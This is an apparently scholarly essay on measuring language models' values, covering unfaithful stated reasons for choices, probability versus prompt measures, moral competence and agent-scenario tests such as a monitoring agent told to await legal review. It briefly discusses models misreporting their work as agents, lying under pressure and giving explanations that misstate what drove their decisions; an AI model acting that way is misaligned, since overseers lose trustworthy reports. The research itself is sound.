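Researchers could avoid much of this fitting if models could report what drives their decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how accurate such reports are. They asked models from four families, with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For a drug, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep to the treatment. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

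The researchers also fitted a weight for each attribute, using 400 training problems per theme. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy 0.8. If option A is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, safety contributes 1.2 and efficacy 1.6. Efficacy is then the main driver of the choice, even if the model's answer is "safety".

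The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems. The model named the attribute that contributed most to its choice 61.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from naming one at random. It named a different attribute 42% of the time when the two largest contributions were close, and 11% of the time when one was clearly larger.

The main driver is an estimate, so when it differs from the model's report, the estimate may be wrong and the report right. Freedman and Toni checked this by removing attributes from the description. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the estimated driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. The estimate was therefore the better guide to what affected the decision, though the reports had some value.

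Freedman and Toni call this pattern superficial belief, borrowing from a philosophical view that to believe something is to behave in stable, suitable ways. The models act as if they had priorities but can only partly report them. Freedman and Toni limit this conclusion to simple artificial choices. If it also holds for moral choices, a model might say it recommended an option for its honesty when the option's kindness had a greater effect on the recommendation.

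### Which behaviour each measure has predicted

The table summarises the main results of these studies.

| Measure | What it has predicted | What it has predicted weakly or not at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilities fitted to choices between outcomes | New choices of the same kind | Quality of written work |
| Ranking of donation recipients | Donation advice, and refusals to give it | Accuracy on reading questions and success in longer tasks |
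| Elicitation tasks | Broad differences between assigned priorities | Choices in social dilemmas without assigned priorities |
| Preferences and errors fitted to one game | Choices in other games, mostly under assigned priorities | The balance of outcomes in some of those games |
| Weights fitted to choices between described options | New choices, and which attributes change a choice when removed | Not yet tested on other behaviour |
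| The model's stated reason | The main driver in about three fifths of choices | The more influential attribute in most disputed cases |

Measured preferences have predicted models' decisions better than they have predicted models' effort. They worked best when the new decision resembled the one used to measure them, such as when models were asked which recipients they favoured and then gave donation advice. The predictions can fail after even a small change in setting. For example, models behaved differently in elicitation tasks and in games, although both involved dividing money.

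All of these studies measured preferences from choices, rankings or direct answers. None tested whether the likelihood of a moral statement, or of a complete answer to a moral question, predicts what a model does in a separate task. Researchers have tested whether first-token probabilities predict the same model's written answer to the same question. This is an easier test, but in some models the probabilities often did not predict the written answer.

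## Whether the competence–performance distinction applies to values

A model can endorse honesty in a questionnaire and then misreport its work when acting as an agent. One explanation is that the model values honesty but something interfered with its conduct. Linguists reason this way when they attribute a fluent speaker's mistake to performance rather than competence. To apply this reasoning to values, researchers need to know which signals reflect the model's values and which reflect interference.

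### Probabilities as competence

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) suggested that, for grammar, a model's string probabilities are the natural place to look for its competence, and that its answers to prompts are performance.

Hu and Levy tested six models that are now very old, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from GPT-3. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judged single sentences and compared pairs of sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy both read the relevant probabilities directly and asked the model a question about the language. Reading the probabilities nearly always did at least as well as asking. The answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the task and the question became less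 like plain word prediction.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He reasoned that a person who misreads a complicated sentence can recover with more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, because its probabilities for a given text are fixed. This argument is weaker now that many models improve when they can compute for longer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model filling the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

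Later experiments also suggest that a model's probabilities are not always closer to its competence than its answers are. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters judged grammar better through their probabilities, but larger ones did better when asked about it directly.

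Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers are reports of its own probabilities. If they are, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, and on grammar questions where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Earlier studies had found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might produce a positive result.

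*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a larger advantage for prompting in a test of emphasis. For example, the question "Who did Phil give a book to?" calls for the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" rather than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". When asked to choose the right sentence in 282 such pairs, the largest Gemma 4 model was correct up to 95.3% of the time, well above its score from string probabilities.

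Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom add emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely outputs, which makes comparing their probabilities less reliable. To test this, the study replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell further for probabilities than for forced choices. Pasternak suggests that probabilities test something like production and prompts test something like comprehension, so researchers need both.

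This matters for values because developers train assistants not to write some moral statements at all. An assistant may give both "Cruelty is fine" and "Cruelty is fine if nobody finds out" tiny probabilities, so comparing them may reveal little about which it would judge worse. Pasternak suggests further tests on socially unacceptable language. For now, there is no general reason to treat a moral statement's likelihood as the model's competence and its answer to a moral question as performance.

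### When interference becomes an excuse

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers should take hidden competence as seriously in models as in people. Besides limits on computation, they describe two other ways in which a capable model can fail:

- **Extra demands.** Models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. One research group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly.
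- **Interference inside the network.** A small network learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results until further training removed them.

Tests of values have similar problems. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Few people would call the resulting shifts in judgment a change of values.

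Applying the distinction to values risks letting a researcher explain away every unwelcome result, so that no behaviour could count against a claim about what a model values. For example, a researcher who claims that a model values honesty could blame its lies in a survey on the option labels and its lies as an agent on pressure to finish the task.

Under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, an auxiliary factor must actually worsen performance and be conceptually separate from the ability under test. This offers some protection against wrongly excusing bad conduct. A researcher who blames a model's lying on the option labels should therefore change the labels and check whether the lying stops, preferably on new questions and after writing down the prediction. Good conduct should get the same scrutiny. If the model is honest only when a system prompt tells it to be, the prompt is an auxiliary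 factor too.

Even with these rules, the excuse about pressure is harder to assess than the excuse about labels. Removing the pressure might well stop the lying, but lying under pressure could be what the researcher wants to study.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities applied the distinction to ethics in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed co-author Joshua May, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

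Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One, the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text without doing any itself. They therefore recommend new questions, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong.

Another obstacle is that many considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A good test has to vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the answer.

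The remaining obstacle is pluralism. May emphasises that moral standards differ between cultures, while Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, emphasise that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. If so, a good answer may show only that the prompt elicited a suitable standpoint.

An earlier experiment supports the concern about familiar questions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare answers to 12 published moral scenarios. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did at least as well as people without philosophical training on every measured aspect of moral reasoning. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several of the models did significantly worse than people at identifying which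 facts mattered. Current models may do better, but the reversal shows how much a neatly written scenario can help a model.

A model could have moral competence in this sense without having good values. It could pass every test of moral competence and have no tendency to act on its moral judgments, just as a swindler can know that breaking promises is wrong and still break them.

### A test without an answer key

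In September 2026, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, proposed a test that doesn't require agreement about the right answer. Their idea is that a model must respond coherently before anyone can ask whether it follows the right values. They placed nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs:

- A monitoring agent can stop a chemical spill but has instructions to wait for legal review.
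- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
- An agent at a financial company can answer a question about data policy directly or just link to the policy.

Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, such as a higher price for the upgrade. Extra versions removed the dilemma by making one option both permitted and preferred by everyone involved. Each model made 10,500 decisions. The table applies the four measures to an invented model.

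| Property | Requirement | Invented result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict stability | Rewording doesn't change how often the model acts | Standard deviation of 11 points between wordings | 0.80 |
| Monotonicity | Rising stakes move the rate in one direction | 10%, 30%, 20%, 60%, 90% | 0.80 |
| Decisiveness | The rate at each level is close to 0% or 100% | The same five rates | 0.37 |
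| Pareto viability | The model takes the option that everyone prefers | It does so 80% of the time | 0.60 |

Monotonicity is the net change divided by the total movement, apart from a correction for sampling noise. Here the rate ends 80 points higher but moves 100 points in total because it dips once. Decisiveness is 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rate at each level. Pareto viability is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices, so guessing scores zero. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four properties, here 0.61, and is zero if any property scores zero.

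The real models' average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed a model's decision rate by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models varied by more than 50 points in at least one case. Success on one job also didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the data policy.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot currently apply to such agents in a meaningful way. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scenarios, each designed to make both options defensible. Decisiveness also depends on the sampling settings, since lowering the temperature to 0 could bring a model's decisiveness score close to 1 without changing the network. The study used a temperature of 0.7 throughout and presents its results as describing a model together with its settings.

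The instability under rewording is harder to dismiss, because rewording that preserves every relevant fact shouldn't reverse a model's decision, whatever the model values.

### Where the analogy with grammar breaks down

Linguists can check a theory of grammar against speakers' judgments, but there is no comparable standard for checking claims about a model's values. Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of the capacity to succeed at a task, which requires such a standard.

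Coherence can't fill this gap, because two models can score almost the same while following nearly opposite policies. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85% to 90% of the time. Their overall scores were 0.81 and 0.80, because the test gives credit for having a policy, whichever policy it is, as Libert and colleagues intended.

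Knowing a norm also differs from being moved by it. Someone who has mastered English normally uses that knowledge whenever they speak, but the important question about values is whether someone who knows a norm also cares about it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review, describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 by Nunes and colleagues. The models' endorsement of abstract values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Both models are old, and even the concrete judgments were only answers to questions, so the gap between endorsement and conduct could be wider.

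Grammar and values differ most awkwardly in how interference should be treated. A linguist can ignore the slips people make when tired or frightened because they aren't part of the grammar. But if someone tells the truth except when frightened, the exception is part of their character. Habits can be part of character too, since a person who thanks waiters without thinking is still polite. Correcting for word frequency is therefore riskier in a test of values than in a test of grammar, because it may remove a habit that belongs to the model's values.

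Some influences, such as the letter printed beside an option, are still plainly noise. Whether influences such as pressure, habit or an assigned role also count as noise depends on what we take a model's values to be.

### A stable system behind noisy outputs

On one view, a model has a single set of values that its outputs reflect imperfectly. People's answers also change with mood and wording, and we don't usually conclude that people have no values. The experiments that separated grammaticality from probability showed that networks can contain information their output probabilities obscure. Libert and colleagues' results also provide some support, because the models responded to the stakes even though wording affected the results. In the chemical spill, every model that wasn't already intervening at the maximum rate intervened more often as the harm increased. Most models also recommended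 the upgrade less often as its price rose.

Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario had monotonicity scores below 0.9, but these high scores are weaker support than they look. A model that flipped a coin at every level would also get a perfect score, because its rate would stay at 50%.

If this view is right, the measures should agree more closely once likelihoods are adjusted for length, word frequency and position. A model that ranks high on honesty by sentence likelihood should then also rank high by answer likelihood and by its choices. Averaging over many wordings should improve predictions of its behavior, including in tasks that never mention honesty. If the measures still disagreed after careful adjustment, defenders of the view would have to name another source of interference and test it.

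### Values that belong to a role or context

The values may instead belong to the characters a model plays. Freire and colleagues cite a proposal to understand a chatbot's dialogue as role-play and a description of language models as "a superposition of perspectives". Role-play would explain why a model can produce orderly but very different preferences when it answers as different politicians, and it fits the finding that preferences shift with the deployment context.

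On this view, the likelihood of an answer is a mixture:

P(answer) = Σ P(role) × P(answer | role)

Suppose the assistant role gives an honest answer with probability 0.9 and every other role gives it with probability 0.3. Before post-training, the assistant role has a weight of 0.1, so the honest answer has probability 0.36. If training raises the weight to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.84. The tuned-to-base log ratio is log(0.84/0.36), or 0.85, although no role has become more honest. A researcher could mistake a change in how often the model plays the assistant for a change in the assistant's values.

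On this view, the likelihood of a bare statement should be weak evidence about the assistant, because it averages over everyone who might have written the statement. Likelihoods measured in the assistant's usual format should predict its conduct much better. Likelihoods should also be stable within a role and change between roles, so averaging over roles would make predictions worse.

Libert and colleagues' paraphrases are a problem for this account because they changed decisions while the job and the instructions stayed the same. A defender could reply that each wording evokes a slightly different character, but then knowing the character would no longer help to predict what the model will do with a new wording.

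### Nothing behind the choices

It may also be a mistake to look for values behind the choices. The network, its settings and the input together determine the probability of every reply. A hidden value that affected none of those probabilities would be undetectable and make no difference to anyone, while one that did affect them would already be included in a full description of the model's dispositions to choose. One of the two hypotheses Libert and colleagues consider is that the incoherence is itself the policy, with no underlying policy to recover.

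On this view, a likelihood directly measures the model's tendency to write a particular text after a particular prompt, rather than providing indirect evidence of a value. A long answer's low probability needs no correction, because the model seldom writes that exact answer. SLOR would not describe anything the model does. The likelihood of "Lying is wrong" would measure how readily the model writes that sentence, and experiments would have to test for any link to lying in other tasks.

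The weakness of this view is that a list of past choices isn't enough to predict what a model will do with a new prompt. That takes regularities that hold across prompts, and some exist, such as the preferences that carried over from one social dilemma to another. Someone who believes only in dispositions to choose can accept these regularities as useful summaries. The remaining disagreement with the stable-system view is about whether a regularity has a single cause inside the network.

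Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the network itself to settle such questions. If altering one internal representation changed a model's decisions about honesty across every wording, job and role, that would be good evidence that those decisions have a single cause. Finding the representation alone wouldn't be enough, since Freire and colleagues point out that a network may contain information it doesn't use.

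### Separating the effects of context and wording

Researchers can also compare the views from the outside, by extending the earlier test of context-specific utilities to cover wording as well. They could put the same choice to a model in several contexts, with several wordings in each, and divide the log-odds into three parts:

log-odds = V + C + W

V is the average for that choice over all contexts and wordings, C is the further effect of the context, and W is the further effect of the wording within that context. If V predicts most new decisions, the model is well described as having a stable system of values. If adding C greatly improves the predictions, the values depend on context or role. If W is large and unpredictable, there may be little to report beyond the individual choices.

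The evidence is mixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that context affected preferences far more than paraphrasing did, while Libert and colleagues found that wording had very large effects. They deliberately balanced their dilemmas, so a modest push could change many decisions. But a modest push can't explain their largest shift, from 0.5% to 99.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 40,000. One possible explanation is that the agent writes some text before it acts, and a small difference at the start could grow as the model builds on that text.

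The competence–performance distinction may apply to some values and not to others. A model could refuse to help with a chemical weapon for almost any wording of the request or role it is given, yet have no settled view about whether to send a customer a link.
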